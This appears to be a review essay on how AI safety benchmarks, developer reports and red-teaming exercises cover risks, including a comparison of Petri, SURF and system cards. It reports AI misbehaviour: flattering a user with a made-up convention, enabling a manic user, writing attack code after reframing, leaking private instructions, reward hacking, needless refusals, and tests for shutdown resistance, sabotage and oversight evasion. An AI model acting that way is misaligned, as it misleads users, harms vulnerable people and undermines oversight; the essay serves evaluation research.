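*Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025) starts from the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report using in their public documents. It selects five that seem likely to bear on regulation and adds a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions.

The researchers compared the questions with the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code names 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, read every question and labelled it with any of these 22 that the question tested, so one question could receive several labels.

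| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | about 105,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 |
| Lack of performance reliability | about 36,000 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
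| Automated AI research | 0 |

There are also no questions about collusion or conflict between AI systems. The researchers conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a developer has assessed the risks in the code. In places they go further and suggest that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities.

The narrower conclusion is well supported, but the broader one doesn't follow. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplies 59% of the corpus, and BBQ, a test for social bias, supplies another 30%. Nobody would expect MMLU to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, because the model would need a computer to try it on, and exam questions don't provide one.

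The selection also excluded some benchmarks that might contain such tests. The researchers left out coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because they saw little direct relevance to safety, although the ability to write software surely matters for automated AI research. Their list of benchmarks in use includes tests from SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported, but these are not among the six. The researchers also know that METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, test models for developers, often confidentially, but they argue that a regulator can't rely on tests outside the standard public record. This is a fair point about accountability, but developers may know considerably more than outsiders can verify.

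The number of questions is also a poor measure of testers' effort. A model can answer a multiple-choice question in a moment, while a single task for an agent can involve hours of work. RepliBench, a test of whether agents can replicate themselves, has 86 tasks. If the researchers had added all of them to the corpus, self-replication would have risen from zero to 0.04% of the questions. It would still look neglected, even though RepliBench covers stolen model weights, access to computing power and ways for a copy to persist.

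The large numbers are also doubtful. About 89,000 of the questions on hallucination come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, which was designed to elicit false statements, contributes only 738. These labels have a large effect when the researchers group the 22 items into four systemic risks. Harmful manipulation accounts for 88.2% of the questions, but most of these are about hallucination and bias, and only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern manipulation itself. Loss of control accounts for 844 questions, or 0.4%. Of these, 813 are about misalignment and mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, which leaves 31 on the rest of the category.

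Experts labelled 597 questions themselves to check Gemini's labels, and the two sets agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This check is informative for common categories but not for rare ones. If the corpus really has 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, a sample of this size would probably contain none of them. In Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini gave the label for hallucination and the label for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully to exactly the same number of questions, 1,852, so it may have been attaching these labels to the same questions as a block. The zero counts are probably still close to the truth, because exam questions about evading oversight would be rare anyway.

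BBQ, a specialised test, accounts for 96.4% of all the questions on bias, and the other five benchmarks together supply the remaining 3.6%. This one test makes bias look thoroughly covered, but whatever it leaves out, such as forms of bias that matter mainly outside Western countries, is missing from nearly all of the bias questions.

### Fuller and emptier rows for agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) includes tests for several of the dangers missing from those six benchmarks. Its matrix maps 40 agent benchmarks to ten kinds of risk. A risk is a benchmark's primary focus if testing for it is an explicit aim, and a secondary focus if some of the test cases touch on it. A benchmark can have more than one primary focus.

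| Risk | Benchmarks with a primary focus on it |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Tool misuse | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Goals that conflict with what users want | 4 |
| Harm to the surroundings, such as physical damage | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

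The six benchmarks on autonomy include RepliBench, which tests self-replication, and others on avoiding oversight, covert sabotage and resistance to shutdown. The shutdown benchmark involved more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, a scale that would be hard to see from a count of its questions. Most of the six date from 2025, the same year as *Bench-2-CoP*, and only one had passed peer review by early 2026. Tests for evading oversight and for self-replication therefore existed, but they were new and not yet among those that developers report as standard. None of the six covers automated AI research. The survey excluded benchmarks that only measure ability, so it would probably not include any tests of automated AI research.

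The row with the most benchmarks has nine, but their coverage is narrower than that number suggests. They test for collusion, leaks of private information between agents, and manipulation of other agents by a compromised one. All nine run in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and give the agents a restricted set of tools. Six measure only safety, so an agent that did nothing could score well. None tests how one agent's mistake might spread to the others. A developer that chose its next test by finding the lowest count in the table would miss these gaps.

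Coverage is also narrow in the other rows. Only five of the 40 benchmarks run agents in containers with real tools or on live systems. Only six test mainly for problems that arise from the agent's own tendencies, while the rest put the agent under pressure from users, other agents, hidden instructions or the design of the task.

Robustness is the emptiest row. Seven benchmarks touch on it, but none makes it a main aim. No benchmark concentrates on whether an agent acts on facts it has hallucinated, whether an early error spreads through a long task, or whether the agent behaves just as safely when the same situation is worded differently. Yet reliability is one of the three best-covered items in *Bench-2-CoP*, with about 36,000 questions. The two findings are compatible because reliability meant things like uneven scores across academic subjects for exam questions, but means consistent behaviour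 during a task for agents. Combining the two audits under a single "reliability" heading would make it seem that the subject needs no more work.

The first author assigned the scores alone. Three language models then looked for mistakes and suggested no change in 99.1% of the cells, but they could see the author's scores, and the researchers say this check doesn't replace a second human coder. A different coder might well move a few benchmarks between primary and secondary focus. This could change the order of rows that differ by one or two, but many judgements would have to change for robustness to become one of the fuller rows.

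### What developers publish about social impacts

The audits so far count tests, and a test can exist without anyone running it on a particular model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked instead at what developers and outsiders had published about models. They read 186 reports that developers issued with a model's release and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored these on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

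The scale runs from 0 to 3. A report scores 0 on a subject if it contains no evaluation of it, and 1 if it mentions the subject only vaguely, for example by saying that the developer checks for bias. It scores 2 if it gives a concrete result but explains little about the method, and 3 if readers can understand how the developer obtained the result and what it means. For costs, which have no benchmark, the researchers looked for details of hardware and resource use.

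First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The difference is real but smaller than these averages suggest, because the researchers collected the two groups differently. They found third-party studies by searching for each subject, so a study of bias was included because it dealt with bias and wasn't marked down for omitting carbon emissions. A developer's report, however, received a 0 for every subject it left out. Of the 1,302 scores for release reports (186 reports on seven subjects), 873, or about two-thirds, are zeros. The other 429 average about 1.7, still well below 2.64, so when developers did write about a subject, they usually gave less detail than third-party evaluators.

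The 0.77 probably also includes material that developers published after a release. For release reports alone, the averages by type of organisation range from 0.36 for government bodies to 0.77 for universities, and companies average 0.56.

Developers wrote most often about sensitive content, which half of the release reports covered in some way. About a third covered bias and 17% covered privacy. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8.06%) mentioned the working conditions of moderators and data workers, and the researchers found no third-party evaluations of these conditions. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't learn from the model who labelled its training data or how much those workers earned.

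Reporting on bias and environmental costs has declined. In the third quarter of 2022, release reports averaged 1.5 on bias and 2.25 on environmental costs. By the second quarter of 2025, the averages were 0.32 and 0.27. The early figures come from only a few models, and newer companies that publish little could have pulled the later averages down. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but its most recent release in the sample mentioned it only vaguely. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. Bias reporting then recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, across 11 models, while environmental reporting fell again to 0.18. One quarter is too short to tell whether the recovery will last.

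To find out why developers leave these subjects out, the researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and nonprofit developers. One person at a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company downplays the subject of bias in the current political climate. Another said companies avoid publishing environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Several said developers pay attention to sensitive content to protect their reputations, since a screenshot of a toxic answer is embarrassing in a way that unequal performance across groups is not.

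Others described practical obstacles. Some said that most of these subjects lack good methods, which take a long time to develop. A model's environmental impact depends partly on where the data centre is, and some providers of computing power won't disclose even its postal code. A nonprofit developer said it lacked the staff.

These answers fit two rival explanations for coverage gaps, incentives and a lack of reliable methods, better than they fit specialisation. Developers had published environmental figures in 2022, so a lack of methods or specialists can't fully explain why they later stopped. Incentives are the more likely cause. For moderation labour and privacy, Reuel and colleagues give more weight to the lack of reliable methods. Nobody in the published interviews blames narrow teams, but the researchers asked about motives and obstacles to reporting and didn't set out to test that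 explanation. The interviews also can't show how common each motive is, because they covered only ten people, mostly from Europe and North America.

The study measures reporting, not testing. A developer that scores 0 for bias may have run many tests without publishing any, and a score of 3 means that a report is clear, even if the test behind it was poor. The decline could therefore mean that companies test less, have become more secretive, or both. The result is much the same for a buyer or regulator, who can't see private tests, but the distinction is crucial to anyone trying to find out whether a model has an undiscovered failure.

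### Why the audits disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement between the audits comes from differences in what each one counted and left out. *Bench-2-CoP* finds that bias receives plenty of attention while catastrophic risks receive almost none. Reuel and colleagues find that developers neglect bias and other social harms. A company could cite either audit to defend spending less on the subject reported as neglected in the other.

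| Audit | What the researchers counted | What lay outside the sample |
|---|---|---|
| *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* | Published benchmarks, by how familiar the risk is | Private tests, and red teaming that nobody turned into a benchmark |
| *Bench-2-CoP* | Questions in six benchmarks | Coding benchmarks, SecureBio's tests, confidential outside evaluations |
| *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* | Benchmarks for agents, by risk | Tests of chat alone, and tests of ability alone |
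| Reuel and colleagues | Detail in published reports on seven social impacts | Evaluations of biosecurity and similar risks |

For bias, both findings can be true. Nearly all of the tens of thousands of questions about bias come from BBQ, and according to *Bench-2-CoP*, only two of the five large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had reported using it. A benchmark's questions count in full towards the 56,000 even if no developer uses it. In the release reports, two-thirds of the models have no published evaluation of bias. The shortage is in the use of the tests or the publication of the results, so adding more questions would not fix it.

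Neither audit covered the evaluations that make up most testing for catastrophic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* left out the specialised evaluations. Reuel and colleagues found reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but excluded them because they deal with subjects outside the seven their study covers. That was reasonable in a study of social impacts, but because they didn't score catastrophic harms, their low averages can't show that developers neglect social harms in favour of catastrophic ones. The zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* likewise can't show that developers prefer to test for bias.

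The choice of categories also limits which gaps an audit can find. An audit using the EU code's list of capabilities and propensities cannot find a gap in the coverage of moderation labour, because the list describes the model and not the people who helped to make it. Similarly, an audit using a list of seven social impacts cannot find a gap in testing for self-replication. Neither list has a category for the flattery of users in distress. An auditor using the EU code might file it under misalignment with human values, where it would look covered because exam questions about ethics are counted in the same category.

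Someone would have to score the same system cards for both kinds of risk on the same scale to learn which kind developers neglect more. The scale from 0 to 3 would work, since developers can describe a test for help with biological weapons as vaguely or as clearly as a test for bias. The scores would still have to be interpreted differently, because a developer may withhold details of a biological test that could help an attacker but rarely has a safety reason to withhold the results of a bias test.

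## Studies of red teams and how they choose what to test

An audit can show that no test covers a harm, but it rarely shows why testers left it out. To find out, researchers have compared accounts of red-teaming exercises and interviewed the people who run them. Their studies suggest that many gaps arise before testing starts, when someone decides what counts as a finding.

### Open and directed instructions

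*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises on systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat. A few organisations asked testers to investigate one danger, such as risks to national security. Most set a broad goal, such as finding any harmful behaviour, and hoped that a varied group of testers would explore many risks.

Some testers with limited time kept provoking the same kind of harm because it was easy to provoke. Crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, so they could easily leave harder areas untested. Teams of experts had fewer limits on their time and explored different risks in more detail. In the earlier example of 100 tester-days, spreading the work helped because each failure counted only once. But if testers get as much credit for the tenth insult as for the first privacy leak, they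 have reason to keep eliciting insults.

More specific instructions would reduce this repetition, but they also steer testers towards whatever the organisers already had in mind. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found no exercise that gave a large crowd both open instructions and plenty of time. They thought that combination might produce a wider range of findings, although experts would still have to judge the results. They also recommended that red teams name the significant risk areas they knowingly left untested, which would take almost no effort.

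In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI attackers instead of people to test how instructions affect red-teaming. They started with five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic and Gray Swan had written for human testers. They had a language model rewrite each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked about making the poison ricin.

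This produced 45 versions of the instructions. For each version, the same attacker model wrote 100 prompts, and a program refined them against each of five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The broadest and narrowest instructions led to more successful attacks than those in the middle, and short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Instructions with examples of harm had higher success rates, while those that defined the harm explicitly had lower ones. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target.

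They conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". That is plausible, but their experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, which an instruction could raise by directing every attack at the same weakness. The results on examples and definitions are also less certain than 22,500 attacks might suggest, because these features came from only five original sets of instructions. The sets that defined harm may have differed from the others in another way that made attacks fail. Human testers may also react differently to the same wording.

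### How companies set the scope

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes how companies choose what to test. Ofcom interviewed experts, spoke to firms and took part in red-teaming exercises. It found that some exercises are open-ended and others target particular harms. Firms may identify those harms from their own risk assessments, users' complaints about earlier versions or regulation. They also consider what the model can produce, who uses it and how.

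These are sensible places to look, but each misses some harms. Users complain, for instance, only when they recognise that something went wrong. In the invented example, the sleepless man would probably have given a good rating to the chatbot that congratulated him on quitting his job.

OpenAI uses similar criteria. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, list known policy problems, expected uses, and areas where the developer expects a new model to be more capable. They also say outside testers should help shape the questions. Testers can then correct the developer's list if the developer involves them before settling the scope.

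Snap, which runs the Snapchat app, took a narrower approach when it paid hackers to test its image features. It gave them descriptions of images to try to produce, about a hundred at first, based on content that its rules prohibited. A member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but still got past the filters. The hackers could choose their methods but not their targets, so if Snap's rules omitted a kind of harmful image, the hackers probably wouldn't have tested for it.

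Ofcom advises firms to define clearly the harm they are testing for. A firm that wants to know how often its chatbot promotes eating disorders, for example, needs a definition to decide which answers count. It needs one even if the definition lowers the number of successful attacks, as the simulation by Feffer, Qian and colleagues suggests it might.

Some gaps come from the law rather than from how firms choose what to test. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so a firm cannot directly test whether its image generator would produce any, however varied its red team is.

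Firms also decide which findings to act on. One expert told Ofcom that a firm is less likely to fix a problem that appears only after a long series of prompts, such as more than 20, because ordinary users rarely go that far. This rule is reasonable when the risk is someone patiently extracting instructions for a crime, but it works poorly for a lonely user who talks to a chatbot every evening, because 20 messages is a short conversation for them.

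### Where lists of harms come from

Testers often don't draw up their own list of harms. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

Participants who reused a dataset usually adopted its harm categories too. Two used AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Kaur used to work out what a clean result proves. One of these participants chose mostly requests about illegal activities, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another participant removed 100 copyright prompts from a different benchmark because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

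People who started from scratch made similar choices. A participant building a dataset about social stigma asked people for examples and read earlier papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. That may suit an American product, but a developer in another country who downloads the dataset would need to know about the choice, because the dataset would otherwise appear to cover stigma there too.

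Automated filters can make these limits harder to notice. One participant used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in real conversations, then kept only those whose answers Llama Guard, a Meta safety classifier, had labelled as harmful. A failure that either tool misses can't enter such a dataset, however often it occurs. Tests that use the dataset will therefore find mostly the kinds of failure that the two tools could already detect.

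Some studies used people's attempts to break real systems. One study set 22 categories before testing began. Another collected the conversations first and then sorted them into six types of risk. Sorting afterwards leaves room for harms nobody expected, but it depends more on the researcher's judgement.

Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single prompts and answers. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although several saw the value of it. One pointed out that only a professional can judge whether instructions for making poison gas would work. All 22 had a background in computer science, and their training influenced how they understood the task. Twenty treated red teaming as a search for prompts that break the model. The other two came from language processing and treated it as detecting bad content, a problem their field had studied for years.

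The study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues provides some of the most direct evidence that specialisation affects what testers look for, but its participants specialised by academic discipline and weren't members of single-harm teams. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The study recruited people who had released or studied public datasets, and excluded work on images, code and security exploits. Its results are therefore a better guide to how gaps arise in public test sets than to how a large developer divides its work.

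Researchers also study some kinds of harm more than others. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms they considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. They thought this balance was wrong. But disagreement about what hate speech is doesn't make it less harmful, so the counts alone don't show that researchers should move their effort elsewhere.

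For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose jobs involved red teaming, including testers, content moderators and product managers. They report that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product was released. They attribute such problems largely to resistance and inertia within organisations, and they recommend more user research and red teaming throughout development.

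A team that never studies its users could miss these risks whether its members are specialists or generalists. However, the sample was small, and some of what the participants missed may reflect their inexperience. More than half had done this work for less than a year, and their average age was 26.

### One team for security and other harms

Microsoft has tried having one team test for both security flaws and other harms. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the company's AI Red Team, set up in 2018. At first, the team mainly looked for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine learning model, and in 2021 it still concentrated on application security. As Microsoft added chatbots and assistants to its products, the team tested more often for harmful content, including hate speech and encouragement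 of self-harm. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

The team describes every operation by the system tested, the person the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness those techniques exploit and the resulting harm. The person may be a criminal or an ordinary user who means no harm. Testers start with the harms that could occur in real use and work backwards to how each might happen. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this order because starting from a favourite attack is less likely to produce findings that matter in practice.

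In one red-team operation, testers checked an image generator for gender stereotypes by asking for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. A conventional security check would not have revealed them. In another operation, testers found that a video application used an outdated component, which an attacker could exploit with a specially made file to reach the company's internal resources. Prompting the model alone would never have revealed that flaw.

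The team has also held long conversations with chatbots while playing users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm. These conversations are similar to the test that nobody ran on the invented chatbot, but such a test might still have missed the problem, because the sleepless man was elated and didn't ask for help. Microsoft was still writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

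The team has a broad remit, but it asks specialists to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons when its own members can't. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI helps define the categories of harmful content, and other teams run the standard benchmarks. A company can thus use specialist knowledge while its teams share responsibility for the whole product.

How well this works is harder to judge. Microsoft wrote the account itself and chose its five cases. The account doesn't include counts of the failures the team found in each category or of those that users discovered later. The team's targets also widened while Microsoft's products were changing, so separate specialist teams might have added the same tests at about the same time.

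Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red teams define their task too narrowly. They write that red teaming began as a way for armies to question their own plans, but that AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in existing models. They want teams to examine seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement. A red team would ask at the first stage whether the problem needs AI, and at the last whether people who move to a replacement will wrongly assume that it behaves like the old system.

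They would keep tests of the model but add another level of testing for risks that arise when models, users and organisations interact. For this level, they recommend teams that include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the model is used, alongside engineers. They think a team of engineers is well suited to finding a model's vulnerabilities but may not notice that a product conflicts with a regulation.

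Their case rests mainly on the history of red teaming and on systems theory, and they don't count how many exercises examine only the model. Microsoft is a partial counterexample. One of its operations attacked a whole system by using hidden instructions to make an application write and run a program that extracted private data. But Bullwinkel and colleagues describe tests of models and products, and say little about questioning the decision to build them.

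Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would require companies to reorganise and would need tools that do not yet exist. They also warn that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, whose behaviour is less predictable. Testing a system from the first idea to retirement is also too large a job for one group, so several groups would have to split the work again, and new gaps could appear between the stages.

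### Whether varied testers find different failures

A common proposal is to recruit more varied testers. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare red teaming with the early days of social media, when companies relied on their own staff to decide which posts were harmful. Those employees were unlike most users, and the companies often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Gillespie and colleagues see a similar risk in AI. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. The analogy gives a reason to expect blind spots, but the essay has no new data that would measure them.

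*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that members of the public can reveal failures in everyday use, and uses the developer never intended, that expert testers may not think of. Several public exercises could in principle have tested this claim. The largest discussed here took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where more than 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children, tried to make leading language models produce harmful content.

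Besides the Singapore exercise, Kennedy and colleagues describe two later ones in the United States. The first, in autumn 2024, was open to any adult resident and was part of a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 457 participants tried to make three language models break their rules as often as possible in three set scenarios. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held at the CAMLIS security conference that October.

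| Exercise | Testers | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early models | 324 crowdworkers | Any bad behaviour |
| GPT-4, 2023 | More than 50 outside experts | Areas that OpenAI thought most risky, revised as testing went on |
| DEF CON, 2023 | More than 2,000 volunteers | Harmful content from leading models |
| NIST pilot, 2024 | 457 enrolled members of the public | Harmful food advice, travel errors and film or television spoilers |
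| CAMLIS, 2024 | People chosen from the pilot's 30 top scorers | Six set categories of risk, in office software |

These exercises show that organisers can recruit large and varied groups, but not that such groups find more kinds of failure. Kennedy and colleagues describe the designs but don't count what the testers found, and Gillespie and colleagues don't break down the DEF CON findings by category. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, who included DEF CON among their six cases, concluded that crowds with little time tended to choose harms that were easy to provoke.

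The rules of an exercise can also limit the benefit of having varied testers. Nurses, lawyers and teachers may have very different ideas about how a chatbot could hurt someone, but they can't use them if the task is to make it reveal the ending of a film. Choosing the highest scorers for the next round favours people who produce many violations, since 30 spoilers might earn more points than one unusual and serious discovery.

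The usual measure of success has the same weakness. According to Ofcom, red teams often report the share of prompts that produced a specified harm. Suppose two teams each send 1,000 prompts. The first gets 200 harmful answers, all of them the same racial insult in different words, and the second gets 20 that reveal 12 different failure modes. The first team scores ten times higher on this measure, even though it found fewer kinds of failure.

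Some of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed know about this problem and try to make their prompts differ by more than a few words. One complained that most of the over 100 harmful actions in a popular dataset are rewordings of one another.

The best reason to expect varied testers to find new kinds of failure is that some attacks require knowledge few people have. Ofcom describes how ActiveFence, a safety company, tested language models in seven languages with native speakers. To test for hate speech in Bengali, the testers used phrases from anti-Hindu propaganda in Bangladesh. An English-speaking team with a translation program would be unlikely to think of these phrases. This example supports recruiting people with different specialist knowledge, but it is weaker evidence on whether a larger crowd of generalists would help.

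### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares single-harm and mixed teams testing the same AI system on the same budget. Feffer, Qian and colleagues changed the instructions but used the same AI attacker throughout. In the NASA inspection experiments, people had different assignments, but they were reviewing short documents.

A direct test would need to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of the testers' expertise. Researchers could form groups of four, each with one expert in bias, one in security, one in privacy and one in mental health. In a random half of the groups, each expert would test only their own area and report alone. In the other half, the experts would test the whole system together. Because every group would have the same mix of expertise and the same number of hours, any average difference between the halves would come from how they divided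 the work.

As in the NASA experiments, the researchers would plant the failures, for example by training an open model to misbehave in particular circumstances and building an assistant around it. Some failures would fall clearly within one expert's area. Others would fall between two areas, like the hidden email instructions that tell an assistant to forward medical records, and a few would fall outside all four. Judges who didn't know how a group had worked would count the failures it found, counting each one only once regardless of how many prompts demonstrated it.

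If specialisation causes gaps, the groups that worked together should find more failures that fall between or outside the experts' areas. They might also find fewer of the difficult failures within each area, because each expert would spend less time there. A developer would need both results, since a group that finds two more cases of flattery but misses a serious privacy leak may not be an improvement.

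The experiment would be expensive because its sample size is the number of groups, not the number of prompts. Suppose that groups of the same kind typically differ by about four failures (the standard deviation), and that working together adds three on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the researchers would need about 28 groups of each kind. If each group worked for five days, the total would be 1,120 tester-days. At eight hours a day and about $100 an hour, which OpenAI reportedly paid its GPT-4 experts, the testers alone would cost about $900,000.

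The researchers could save money by having experts work alone and pooling their findings afterwards, as the NASA researchers did. That would show whether people with open assignments notice different things from people with narrow ones, but it would leave out the experts' conversations. A mixed team may find some failures only because the security expert mentions something odd and the mental-health expert realises why it matters.

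## Different testers examining the same models

Nobody has run that experiment, but several testers have examined the same AI models in different ways. When one finds a failure that another missed, the comparison reveals a coverage gap without anyone planting a failure first. Because the testers also differed in method, access and budget, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of specialisation. They are more useful for showing what a particular way of testing tends to miss.

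### One standard, tested in three ways

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a constitution, a document of about 30,000 words on how they should behave. In 2026, a small group of researchers split it into 205 testable statements, which also gave them a map of possible failures. One statement was that a model should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. The researchers tested seven models against these statements and compared the results with those of a second search method and with the developers' system cards.

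Their main tool was Petri, which Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes as an open-source framework for automated audits. One AI model, the auditor (Claude Opus 4.5 in this study), invents a scenario, plays the user and fakes the results of the tested model's tool calls. It adapts to each answer and can keep pressing the tested model for up to 30 turns. A judge scored each transcript on 38 dimensions, and Claude then reviewed the suspicious ones to decide which were real violations.

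The researchers did the same with OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for GPT models, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor.

| Model | Violations of Anthropic's constitution | Violations of OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 205 transcripts (2.0%) | 11 of 197 (5.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 238 (2.9%) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 204 (4.4%) | not tested |
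| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 of 205 (7.3%) | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 of 200 (15.0%) | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33 of 267 (12.4%) | 12 of 196 (6.1%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 of 207 (15.0%) | 7 of 197 (3.6%), at medium reasoning effort |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 23 of 197 (11.7%) |

These rates come from tests in which an auditor was trying to cause a violation, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see one. The small differences between the rates could also easily be due to chance. With four violations in 205 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 4.6 is about 0.8% to 4.9%, which includes the rate for Opus 4.6.

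Claude and GPT-5.2 each did better on their own developer's rules, partly because the two companies disagree about what a model should do. When a user asked about a developer's private instructions, Sonnet 4.6 revealed them. OpenAI's rules forbid this, but Anthropic's emphasis on honesty is a reason to do it. A violation also isn't always harmful. GPT-5.2 ignored a developer's ban on mental-health advice to direct a suicidal user to a crisis line, and the judge recorded a violation but gave the model full marks for admirable behaviour.

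Petri was best at finding failures that appeared under sustained pressure. In one scenario, a simulated user who had barely slept for 72 hours had put $45,000 on credit cards for an app that would pick shares by interpreting dreams. GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs and declined to help with an investor pitch, so a test that marked only the first reply would have passed it. The user then asked for "just one thing", and two turns later the model wrote a 14-section business plan that included a request for funding. OpenAI had foreseen this harm, and its Model Spec contains a worked example of nearly the same situation.

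The second method, SURF, looks for single prompts instead of conversations. It starts with a description of a bad behaviour, sends the model a sample of prompts, and has a judge score how clearly each reply shows that behaviour. It then samples more prompts like the ones that produced the behaviour and repeats. The researchers used it on four Claude models and the 55 statements they considered most important.

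SURF found between 88 and 106 violations per model, many involving invented facts. In one case, a user asked how much someone should save each month and demanded the answer $154.47. Sonnet 4.6 correctly worked out $132.42, then gave $154.47 and made up a financial convention to explain the difference. Invented facts accounted for about three-quarters of the violations in three of the models. In Sonnet 4.5, needless refusals and one-sided political answers were more common.

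The two methods would give a buyer opposite impressions of progress between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The violation rate in Petri's tests fell from 7.3% to 2.0%, while the number of violations SURF found rose from 101 to 106. But SURF's counts aren't rates. It concentrates on whatever works, so a model with one persistent weakness can produce a hundred violations. To save money, the researchers also gave SURF all the statements in a section at once, which let it exploit the easiest and neglect the others.

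The system cards covered things that neither tool had tested. They reported how often prompt injection succeeded, how models behaved when operating a computer through its graphical interface, and whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. They also described reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the intended task. Some of these tests need a special environment or expert knowledge, so running Petri for longer would probably not replace them.

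Testers who covered the same subject sometimes reached different results. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reported that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. Petri got the same model to write working code for attacking industrial equipment by presenting the task as a training exercise. Both results can be true because Petri built up its scenario over several turns. With Opus 4.6, Petri found no violations of Anthropic's absolute prohibitions, but the system card described a case in which the model recognised an illegal drug and still helped to make it.

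The researchers warn that Petri is noisy and that they couldn't afford to run it several times per statement. Another run might find different failures, so some of the apparent difference between methods may be chance. They also used Opus 4.6 to help identify what the tools missed but the system cards covered, and vice versa. The audit was not fully independent of Anthropic, because the company made Petri and its models did much of the auditing and judging.

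System cards may also omit failures that the developer knows about. The card for GPT-5.2 has 27 pages, and the card for Opus 4.6 has 213.

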